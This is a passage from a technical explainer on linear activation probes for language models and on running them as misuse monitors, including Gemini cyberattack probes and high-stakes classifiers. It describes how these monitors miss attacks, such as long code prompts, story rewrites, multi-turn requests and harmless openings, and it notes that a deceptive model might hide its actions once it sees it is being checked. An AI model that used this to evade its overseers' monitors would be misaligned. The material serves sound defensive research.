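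These gains may not fully carry over to other text, because Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested the truthfulness directions on the same benchmark. The discriminant relies on the noise having the same covariance in deployment as in the data used to compute it. Suppose some new property of the texts in deployment adds noise with variance 4 to the second entry of our example. Subtracting that entry now adds this noise to the score, so the separation along (1, −1) drops from 2 to 0.89, while the separation along (1, 0) remains 1.41.

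### Logistic regression

Logistic regression learns the weights by trial and correction. It converts a score to a probability that the text is positive,

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −log(probability assigned to the correct label), usually plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of w.

If training starts from w = 0 and b = 0, every text starts with p = 0.5. The first step adds the positive activations and subtracts the negative ones, so it moves w along Δμ if the two sets are the same size. Later steps give more weight to texts that the probe still misclassifies or barely classifies correctly, which turns w away from Δμ. A strong penalty keeps w short and close to Δμ in direction. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, training with a weak penalty and plenty of data gives the Fisher direction.

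With fewer texts than dimensions, some plane will almost always separate the two sets perfectly. Making w longer then keeps reducing the loss, so without a penalty its length grows without limit. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction tends toward the one with the widest gap between the two sets, which is determined by the few texts nearest the gap. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales each entry of the activations to mean 0 and variance 1 and uses a penalty strength of 10. Both settings come from earlier work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

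Logistic regression and the difference in means sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 between the two directions for compassion. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the two sets overlapped more. In our example, the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, −1) is 0.71.

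Logistic weights also tend to be less stable than differences in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions computed from separate halves of the topics in its data. For English texts read at the last token, the differences in means agreed at 0.86 in one model and 0.88 in another, while the logistic weights agreed at 0.52 and 0.68. In Yoruba, neither method gave a reproducible direction in the first model (0.11 and −0.02). The comparison used one fixed penalty and did not search for the layers where logistic weights are most stable, so it may understate how stable they can be.

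### Detection weights and activation patterns

The discriminant in our example gives the second entry a weight of −1 only to cancel the effect of length. Deception does not affect that entry, even though its weight is negative.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A decoder may put large weights on sensors that record only noise, because this lets it cancel the same noise in other sensors. Such weights could badly mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. Haufe and colleagues distinguish the filter, meaning the weights that extract a signal, from the pattern, which describes how the recordings change when the signal is present.

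A filter w can be converted to a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of all the activations, with both sets pooled:

a = Σₕw.

If the two sets are the same size, the gap between their averages adds 1 to the variance of the first entry, so Σₕ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying Σₕ by (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which is Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds for the Fisher discriminant in general, so the difference in means is the pattern that corresponds to the discriminant's filter.

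The distinction between patterns and filters matters when someone interprets a direction by comparing it with others. Length moves activations along (1, 1), and deception moves them along (1, 0), so the two patterns have a cosine of 0.71. The filter for deception, (1, −1), has a cosine of 0 with the length pattern because it has to ignore length. A researcher who compared the deception filter with the length pattern might conclude that the model represents deception and length separately, even though their patterns overlap heavily.

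The choice between the filter and the pattern also matters for steering. Steering adds a vector to the activations, so the pattern is the more natural candidate, though whether it works better has to be tested. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) argues that the pattern is also the right choice for specifying a concept. Its results improved steadily as it moved from the filter toward the pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which species correlates with background. However, this is only one image dataset, and a pattern can still include a confound such as length.

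### The main component of paired differences

Another method looks for the direction in which paired texts differ most. It computes dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for each pair and takes w to be the first principal component, the unit vector along which the differences have the greatest variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally centres the data first by subtracting the mean. If every difference runs from negative to positive, that mean is Δμ, so centring removes the difference the researcher wants to find. The order within pairs therefore has to vary, so that Δμ enters some differences with a plus sign and others with a minus sign and counts as variance.

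The data has the same variance along w and −w, so PCA cannot determine which of the two points toward the concept. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to choose the sign by a majority rule, so that higher scores indicate the concept.

PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, whether or not that variance comes from the concept. If the texts in our example are paired at random and the order within pairs varies, the first component is about (1, 0.30). This direction adds some of the length noise instead of subtracting it, so the separation falls to 1.22, below that of the difference in means. If the texts in each pair have the same length, u cancels within the pair and PCA gives (1, 0).

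In real activations, the first component may not contain the concept. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) applied the method to statements about which country a city is in, using one layer of Llama-2-7B. At the token that gives the answer, the first component classified the statements with 99% accuracy. At the full stop, one token later, its accuracy was 51%, while the second component's was 97%. For statements comparing numbers, the information at the full stop was mainly in the fourth component.

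Ribeiro and colleagues describe the choice between PCA and the difference in means as a trade-off. PCA loses the concept if something else, such as length or formatting, dominates the differences, while the difference in means keeps the concept along with any confounds. They tested 576 configurations on correct and incorrect computer programs. Of the choices they varied, only the choice of construction method generalised across benchmarks.

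### Contrast-consistent search

All these methods need labels, even if only to choose the direction's sign. This is a problem when the concept is truth and people cannot answer the question reliably. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs only pairs of contradictory answers, without labels for which answer is true.

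For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS creates one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and collects an activation from each. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. This removes the average effect of the word but keeps the effect of truth, because "Yes" is the correct answer to some questions but not others.

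A linear probe then converts each activation to a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises probabilities of contradictory answers that don't add up to 1. A probe could minimise it by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

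Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can separate true statements from false ones but cannot identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires a small amount of label information. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined by "and".

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When prompts to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This suggested that CCS might find what a model represents as true even when its output is false.

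Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nothing in the loss refers to truth. A probe that tracked any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, could also have zero loss. If it returned p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for the rest, the probabilities would add up to 1 and be fully confident, so the loss would be zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can represent such a property, or that training would find it, so the paper also reports experiments.

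In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and in many runs the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a direction for the word alone would raise p⁺ and p⁻ together and violate consistency. The probe must have used a direction for the combination of the word and the answer.

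A more realistic test included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. PCA on the differences gave similar results, so the results seem to depend mostly on the pairs and the normalisation rather than the consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

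Schouten and Bloem later traced the preference for prominence to the confidence loss. This loss rewards large scores, and for weights of a fixed length, large scores come from directions in which activations vary a lot. On five datasets where CCS works well, removing the confidence loss reduced accuracy from 87–100% to 60–70%. The loss is meant only to prevent the answer 0.5, but preventing that answer by other means did not restore the accuracy. Removing the consistency loss left accuracy at 81–100%.

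Their alternative looks for directions along which the two activations in a pair cancel when added, relative to how much activations vary along that direction overall. It has an exact solution, so unlike CCS it does not depend on a random starting point. It also ranks directions by how well they meet the condition, which helped explain why CCS had failed on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The highest-ranked direction on COPA separated pleasant from unpleasant outcomes, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The method reveals a competing feature, but a person still has to identify which direction represents truth.

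Other repairs have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately, to remove features such as the added word. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried variants of this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and did not think they changed the overall findings. In their main tests on school mathematics problems, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character endorsed one of two solutions at random. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, presumably because tense is less prominent to the model.

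The same study tested whether methods could detect the factual accuracy of political statements, and nearly all of them tracked the statements' political leaning instead. One of these was a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, so a few labels from an easier task do not necessarily solve the problem. Combining many probes, or mixing CCS with labelled easy examples, helped in some tests but not others.

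CCS also works poorly for rare events, which are usually what a monitor has to catch. If nearly all the training claims are true, normalising away the difference between "Yes" and "No" also removes the difference between true and false. When 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on them without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. The number-comparison probe reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

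Farquhar and colleagues' objection therefore still holds for CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching human supervision without human labels, but it uses a different method, which searches for a set of labels that are consistent and mutually predictable under the model. There is little reason to use an unsupervised method for a concept that people can label.

### Layer, token and scale

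Ribeiro and colleagues compute a direction for every layer, keep the layer that does best on a validation set, and report results on separate test data. Choosing the layer on the test data would overstate performance, because the best of 32 layers scores highest partly by chance. Trying every layer may not be necessary. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, at about 44% of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best.

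The choice of token is harder to settle in general. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, CCS did better at the answer than at the full stop for number comparisons (100% against 91%), but worse for judging whether one sentence follows from another (71% against 85%). Ribeiro and colleagues compared the last token with an average over the whole response, and each did better on one of the two benchmarks. The designer of a monitor for long conversations must also choose how to combine the scores of many tokens.

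Centring the activations by subtracting the same vector from each one leaves the difference in means unchanged and shifts every score by a constant, which b can absorb. The monitor must centre new activations on the training data's average. If it used each new batch's own average instead, a batch made up entirely of deceptive texts would get the same average score as a batch of honest ones.

Many researchers also divide each entry by its standard deviation, which stops a few large entries from dominating a penalised probe. Weights learned this way apply to the rescaled activations, so researchers have to divide them by the same standard deviations before comparing them with a direction in the original space. Rescaling treats each entry separately, so it does not replace the discriminant. In our example, the difference in means would still give the second entry a weight of 0, and length would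 still add noise.

### Removing the main components of neutral text

Unlabelled text offers a cheaper way to deal with shared noise. A researcher runs neutral passages through the model, finds the first few principal components p₁, p₂, … of their activations, and removes them from the direction:

w′ = w − (w·p₁)p₁ − (w·p₂)p₂ − …

If the neutral texts in our example vary mainly in length, their first component is close to (1, 1)/√2. Removing it from the difference in means, (2, 0), leaves the Fisher direction, (1, −1). If the neutral texts instead have the same covariance as the labelled sets, their first component is (0.85, 0.53), and removing it gives a direction of about (1, −1.62). This direction subtracts too much of the second entry, but its separation of 1.70 is still better than the 1.41 of the difference in means.

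Removing the first few principal components is a cruder version of what the regularised family does. Along a principal component with within-class variance e, Sadeghi and Becker's formula multiplies the corresponding part of Δμ by λ/(e + λ). A component with variance 100λ keeps about 1% of its contribution, and one with variance λ/100 keeps about 99%. Removal instead multiplies the first few components by 0 and the rest by 1. But it doesn't need a covariance estimate from the labelled examples, and it uses neutral text, which is plentiful.

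Removing a main component of neutral text may also remove part of the concept. In the earlier toy example, calm minus the average of four other emotions gave (2, −1), with pleasantness as the first entry and arousal as the second. If neutral passages vary mostly in pleasantness, removing that component leaves (0, −1), a direction for low arousal alone. This would help a monitor for low arousal, but a monitor meant to tell calm from despair would lose pleasantness, the only entry on which the two differ.

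## Running a probe as a monitor

Suppose a user pastes the code of a website's login page into a chat and asks how to get past the password check. A monitor for cyberattack requests copies the activations from one layer, usually near the middle, and computes a score for each token. It then combines the scores into one number for the whole prompt and compares it with a threshold. The model answers as usual if the number is below the threshold. Otherwise, the operator can refuse the request, keep the conversation for a person to review, or pass it to a slower and more accurate classifier.

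All of this can happen before the model writes its first word. The monitor can also keep scoring while the model answers, since each new token has its own activation.

### Combining the token scores

The login code may be thousands of tokens long and the request only a dozen, so the monitor's result depends heavily on how it combines the token scores. In a simplified example, the request has five tokens that each score 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The table compares three prompts: ten tokens that end with the request, 1,000 tokens that begin with the request and continue with code, and 1,000 tokens of harmless code in which one odd token scores 4.

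| Method | Short request | Request, then long code | Harmless code, one odd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.975 | −0.995 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 3.97 | 1.14 | −0.35 |

The last token's activation can in principle reflect the whole prompt, but it may contain little information about the request after a thousand tokens of code. The mean misses the long attack because each extra token of code moves it closer to −1.

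The maximum catches both attacks, but a single harmless token that scores above the threshold causes a false alarm, and longer prompts are more likely to contain one. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 100-token prompt and 99.99% for a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest mean score over a short window keeps one odd token from determining the result. But it misses anything that builds up over a longer stretch, such as a plan that a user reveals over several messages, each harmless by itself.

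The softmax-weighted mean weights each score s by e^(s/φ). The result is close to the maximum when φ is small and close to the ordinary mean when φ is large. The table uses φ = 1, which gets all three prompts right, but the problem with length returns in longer prompts. If the code after the request grows to 100,000 tokens, the score falls to −0.96.

An attention probe learns two directions. One, q, determines how much weight a token gets, and the other, v, determines its score:

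s = Σ e^(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σ e^(q·hⱼ),

where hⱼ is the activation at token j. The probe can learn to give little weight to code or formatting, but it can also give too much weight to the wrong words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, show a prompt about a jammer. The word "jammer" got a high score, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe rated the prompt as harmless.

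Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor can update an attention probe at each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. It keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator of the probe's weighted average and adds one term to each, so total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

A monitor that averages over tokens gets the same score whether it averages the activations and then applies the probe, or applies the probe to each token and then averages the scores. The order does matter for the maximum. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, took the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens and then applied a probe. This did worse than using the last token alone, which makes sense if single entries have no particular meaning, because the resulting vector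 mixes values from unrelated tokens.

### Following four concepts through a text

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tracked the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy word by word. The University of Toronto researchers want a large collection of probes that need little compute and that anyone can retrain for a new model, so they put much of their effort into contrasting texts that other researchers can reuse.

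OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two texts for each of 30,000 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The passages were one to three sentences long. One text had the concept and the other didn't, and both imitated the passage's sentence structure. In one pair for ambition, the text with the concept was '"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently', and the text without it was '"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty'. The setting, such as workplaces, sport or politics, changed every five examples.

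GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions, so the researchers also used it to label every text. They refined the labelling prompt until GPT-4o was over 90% accurate on at least 360 texts that people had labelled. They then kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, leaving 8,296 to 15,350 texts per concept.

The study covered seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, an ambition probe that read the last token was close to 50% accurate on the input embeddings, where the last token is usually just a punctuation mark. Its accuracy was 81% after the first layer, 91% after the fifteenth and 92% after the last. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reached 89%.

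The researchers also reduced the activations to a few principal components, so that the probe had fewer weights, mainly to check that it was not learning the concept by itself. After the fifteenth layer of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 weights, 78% with 40, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. Going from 80 weights to all 4,096 more than halved the error at this layer, although Abdelwahab and colleagues describe the gains beyond 80 weights as diminishing. After the last layer, the same increase raised accuracy only from 88% to 92%. As another check, they trained the probe on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

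A much simpler ambition probe, which used only the average of a text's input embeddings before the model had processed them, was also 87% accurate. In effect, it gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores. Words like "aim" and "reach" can get high scores, and a few of them are enough to classify a text of one to three sentences. The texts therefore still differed greatly in vocabulary after their sentence structure was matched, and a probe could get most of its accuracy without using anything the model works out from context.

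To test the probes on longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 stories per concept. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two linking sentences. The concept appears only in those two sentences, and the researchers discarded any story in which the labelling prompt found it elsewhere. They then ran the probes trained on the short texts after every word. Averaged over the 50 stories, the ambition score in Llama-3-8B rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. The other concepts and models showed similar trends. In a separate example, probes for ambition and investigation responded to different parts of the same sentence.

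The rise and fall disappeared when the probe read the average of all activations since the start of the story. Suppose each linking sentence scores 1, every other sentence scores −1, and all sentences have the same length. After the first ten sentences, the running average is −1. The first linking sentence raises it to (1 − 10)/11 = −0.82. After the second, which is sentence 22, it is (2 − 20)/22, again −0.82. The average never gets near 0 because the concept fills only one sentence in eleven, whereas in the short texts it could fill the whole text.

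Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than register which words appear. But the failed averages came from layer 13, where the activations already reflect context, so the averaging itself caused the failure. A fairer comparison would average the input embeddings over only the current sentence, and it might show that vocabulary alone tracks the concept reasonably well.

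An operator would also need to know how often the probe is wrong about a single sentence in a single story, which an average over 50 stories does not show. GPT-4o wrote both the training texts and the stories, so the experiment is a weak test of how the probes would do on human writing.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on text from other sources. Their concept was a "high-stakes" conversation, one in which the model's output or actions could lead to significant harm, such as a discussion of medical treatment. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

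When the researchers asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes examples, certain words made the stakes too easy to guess. They then had it invent situations first and write messages for each, varying the tone, length, language and style. The messages include a high-stakes complaint about negligence on a construction site and a furious but low-stakes argument about where to have dinner, so that strong emotion would not give away the label. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed those rated 4 to 7. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor".

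The tests used six existing datasets, including doctor–patient dialogues, medical records, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled these, and manual checks mostly agreed with its labels. The average AUROC was above 0.91. Of the six ways of combining token scores, attention, softmax and the mean worked best, while using the last token consistently worked poorly. The maximum and the windowed maximum did nearly as well as the best methods on the doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to determine the label.

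The researchers compared the probes with language models that classified the same conversations. The probes did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. Larger models with a suitable prompt did better. At a threshold that an operator might want to use, with a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations despite an AUROC above 0.9, and the best language model detected 55%.

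Probes use far less computation than language models used as monitors. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the attention probe needs about 16 million arithmetic operations. By the researchers' formulas, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion, roughly a million times as many, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 trillion, roughly 8.5 million times as many. These figures leave out the computation needed to produce the activations, because the researchers assume that Llama-3.3-70B is already running to answer the user. An operator who had to run it only for the probe would save no computation.

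Probes are also easy to adapt. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test sources improved their performance, and with more examples they outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned language models might have improved too, but the researchers did not give them the extra examples.

Hand-written prompts exposed some simple mistakes. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes or a harmless opening could lower the score of a dangerous request. One prompt opened by asking for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, then asked for instructions on harassing people in the street.

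### Rare concepts and second checks

Half of the conversations in these tests were high-stakes. An operator is usually looking for something much rarer, in which case most alerts will be false even if the false positive rate is small.

Suppose the concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 messages, and a probe detects 90% of these with a false positive rate of 1%. Of a million messages, 100 contain the concept, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative messages, 98.9% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

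Raising the threshold would lower the false positive rate, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flags to be right at the same detection rate. To confirm a rate that low, the operator would need to run the probe on more than 33,000 harmless messages with no flags, because the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 3/n when a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless messages.

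Operators can instead send the flagged messages to a second classifier. If it confirms 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, it keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 45% of the final flags are right. The second classifier takes more compute, but it reads only 1% of the traffic. The two checks together miss nine more cases than the probe alone, detecting 81% instead of 90%.

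The calculation assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent. If the same misleading words cause errors in both, and the second confirms 20% of the probe's false alarms, only about 4% of the final flags are correct. An operator therefore has to measure the second classifier's errors on messages the probe has already flagged.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its score with the probe's. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as sending all of them. Looking for doubtful cases near the median is sensible when half of the conversations are positive. If only 1 in 10,000 is positive, the conversations near the median are almost certainly harmless, and this rule would waste the second model's compute on them.

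Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The monitor accepts prompts whose probe scores fall below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. They keep both thresholds fixed because an attacker could exploit a random rule by sending the same request until it got through.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini had to work on prompts of up to a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short prompts, because the activations for long ones did not fit in their processors' memory. They made long test prompts by placing a short request before, after or among the files of large code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

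Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on separate short prompts. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts had ten times the weight of the missed attack rate, because real attacks are so rare. The false alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions had less than half the weight of the missed attack rate. The table gives some of the results.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
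|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts for the reason given earlier. Learned attention also fails, but only at longer prompt lengths. If ten tokens of a request each get 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, they still receive only about 0.1% of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

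The moving average in the second row gives the newest token half of the weight, the token before it a quarter, and so on. The probe's score for a text is the highest value this average reaches. This method finds nearly all the long attacks, but it also flags many harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

The researchers proposed two main alternatives, one of which is MultiMax. Like their attention probes, it passes each activation through a small neural network and has several sets of learned weights, called heads. Each head takes its highest score over all tokens, and the probe adds up these scores. A long text therefore cannot dilute the score, but false alarms become a problem. One version with 20 heads flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

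The other design, which they selected for further tests, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although its training included no long prompts. (Neither design is strictly a linear probe, because both start with a neural network.) Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

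The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs they kept took a maximum over tokens, much like MultiMax. But AlphaEvolve's feedback included some long prompts, so its success is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts to long ones.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family, missed 21% of the rewritten requests. In the main results, Flash has the lowest weighted error at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe and 6.2% for the linear probe with the mean, although Kramár and colleagues state in places that their probes outperform the language models. There is considerable uncertainty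 around the best figures.

In tests, a probe combined with Flash did better than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe classified the clear cases and sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash. Sending more would have raised the error again, which suggests that the probe is more accurate than Flash on some prompts with extreme scores. However, an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash.

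All these error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how many flags are right when Google's misuse probes run in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues credit the moving-average probe to a 2025 study of similar monitors by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. That study also found that a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance and took little more compute than the probe alone. A 2026 Anthropic study uses activations from every layer instead of one, which Kramár and colleagues did not test.

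### Asking a question before reading

A monitor can also use the model to combine evidence from across the text. In prompted probing, the monitor appends a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and applies a linear probe to the activation at the last token. To prepare an answer, the model has to collect the relevant information from the whole passage, which makes the last token a much better place to probe than it would be without the question.

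Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, tested this on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Prompted probes were usually the best choice when there were few labelled examples. With more examples, other probes matched them. The researchers also compared the probes with the model's preference for answering "Yes" or "No" to the added question. Using this preference worked well without any training, but all the probes were better at detecting wrong factual answers once they had enough data. Combining a prompted probe's score with the model's answer was no better than using whichever of the two worked better alone.

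Adding the question takes more compute, because the model has to process the conversation again in a new format. When there are many concepts, putting the question only at the end limits the extra compute. For a 2,000-token conversation and ten 40-token questions, the model can process the conversation once and then each question separately, for a total of 2,400 tokens. If each question also came before the conversation, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each concept, for a total of more than 20,000 tokens. In the experiments, putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as putting it in both places.

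Tillman and Mossing note that they made little effort to improve the question and did not let the model reason before answering, so the comparison may underrate the model's own answers. They also observed informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly outperformed their best methods on harassment and violence.

Adding a question changes what the probe measures. A high score then shows that the model can recognise violence when asked about it, which is enough for filtering text but is weaker evidence that the model represented violence while writing. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a question reveals to a model that might deceive its overseers that someone is checking, and could prompt it to hide what it has done. A probe that only reads existing activations does not alert the model in this way.

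### Adding products of entries

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and adds a constant, so it cannot detect a concept that depends on how two entries combine. Suppose that texts with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) contain a concept and texts with (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do not. For any linear probe with constant term b, the scores of the first two texts add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the other two, so the two texts with the concept cannot both score above the two without it. The product of the two entries separates them, since it is 1 for the first two texts and −1 for the others.

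Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to the usual score. With activations of 4,096 entries, a separate weight for every pair would take almost 17 million weights. They therefore use a sum of squared projections:

s = b + w·h + λ₁(u₁·h)² + λ₂(u₂·h)² + …

In the example, u₁ = (1, 1), u₂ = (1, −1), λ₁ = 1/4 and λ₂ = −1/4 give exactly the product of the two entries. Each additional square adds only 4,097 weights. Cubes and higher powers can be added in the same way.

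Training first fits an ordinary linear probe, then holds its weights fixed while fitting the squared terms, the cubed terms and so on, one degree at a time. The monitor can therefore stop after any degree and still have a working classifier. It first computes the linear score and converts it to a probability. If the probability is close enough to 0 or 1, the monitor stops. Otherwise, it adds the next term. Most messages need only the linear probe, and the method does not require a second language model.

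Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. In some of the four models, the longer formula was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe on certain categories of harmful prompt. It matched or beat small neural networks with the same number of weights. Stopping early worked about as well as using the full formula, and on average used only slightly more weights than the linear probe.

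With early stopping, the method computes the extra terms only for doubtful cases, so they cannot correct a linear probe that is confident but wrong. The method also averages the activations over all tokens before computing any terms, which would dilute a short request in a very long prompt, just as it does for a linear probe.

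## Detecting a concept the text does not state

Most of the monitors described so far are meant to detect things that a careful reader could also find in the text, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Their main advantage is that they cost less than the reader. A probe would be more valuable if it also detected concepts that the text never states, which could happen in two ways.

A text may imply a concept without stating it. For example, a user who has lost all their savings and just received an eviction notice is probably desperate, and a reader could infer this as easily as a probe could detect it. A model may also represent a concept while writing about something else. If its activations weakly represent aquariums while it writes about a clock, a reader could not tell from the text.

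A model computes its activations from its weights and the text it is given, including any instructions. So a probe can detect a concept that the model's answer doesn't state, but someone who reads the whole conversation may find the source of the concept there. That reader can't see which parts of the conversation the model is still using when it writes a particular word.

### Thinking about aquariums

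In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can represent a concept while writing text that does not state it. A typical prompt tells the model to write only "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" while thinking about aquariums. A second version tells it not to think about aquariums. The model writes the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in the activations at that sentence's tokens must come from the instruction.

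To get a direction for aquariums, Lindsey asked the model to talk about aquariums and recorded its activation at the last token before its reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activation at the same token for 100 other words, such as "desks", "honey" and "justice". Like the direction for calm, this one is a contrast with an average, but it uses a single positive example. The model is about to talk about aquariums at that token, so the direction may partly represent the topic of the coming answer. The experiments used 50 words and 50 sentences, combined at random.

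The score at each token of the sentence is the cosine between the activation and the direction. As a baseline, Lindsey computed the same cosine for the directions of unrelated words, such as "islands" and "zebras". If the instruction pushed activations toward concrete nouns in general, the unrelated words would score higher too.

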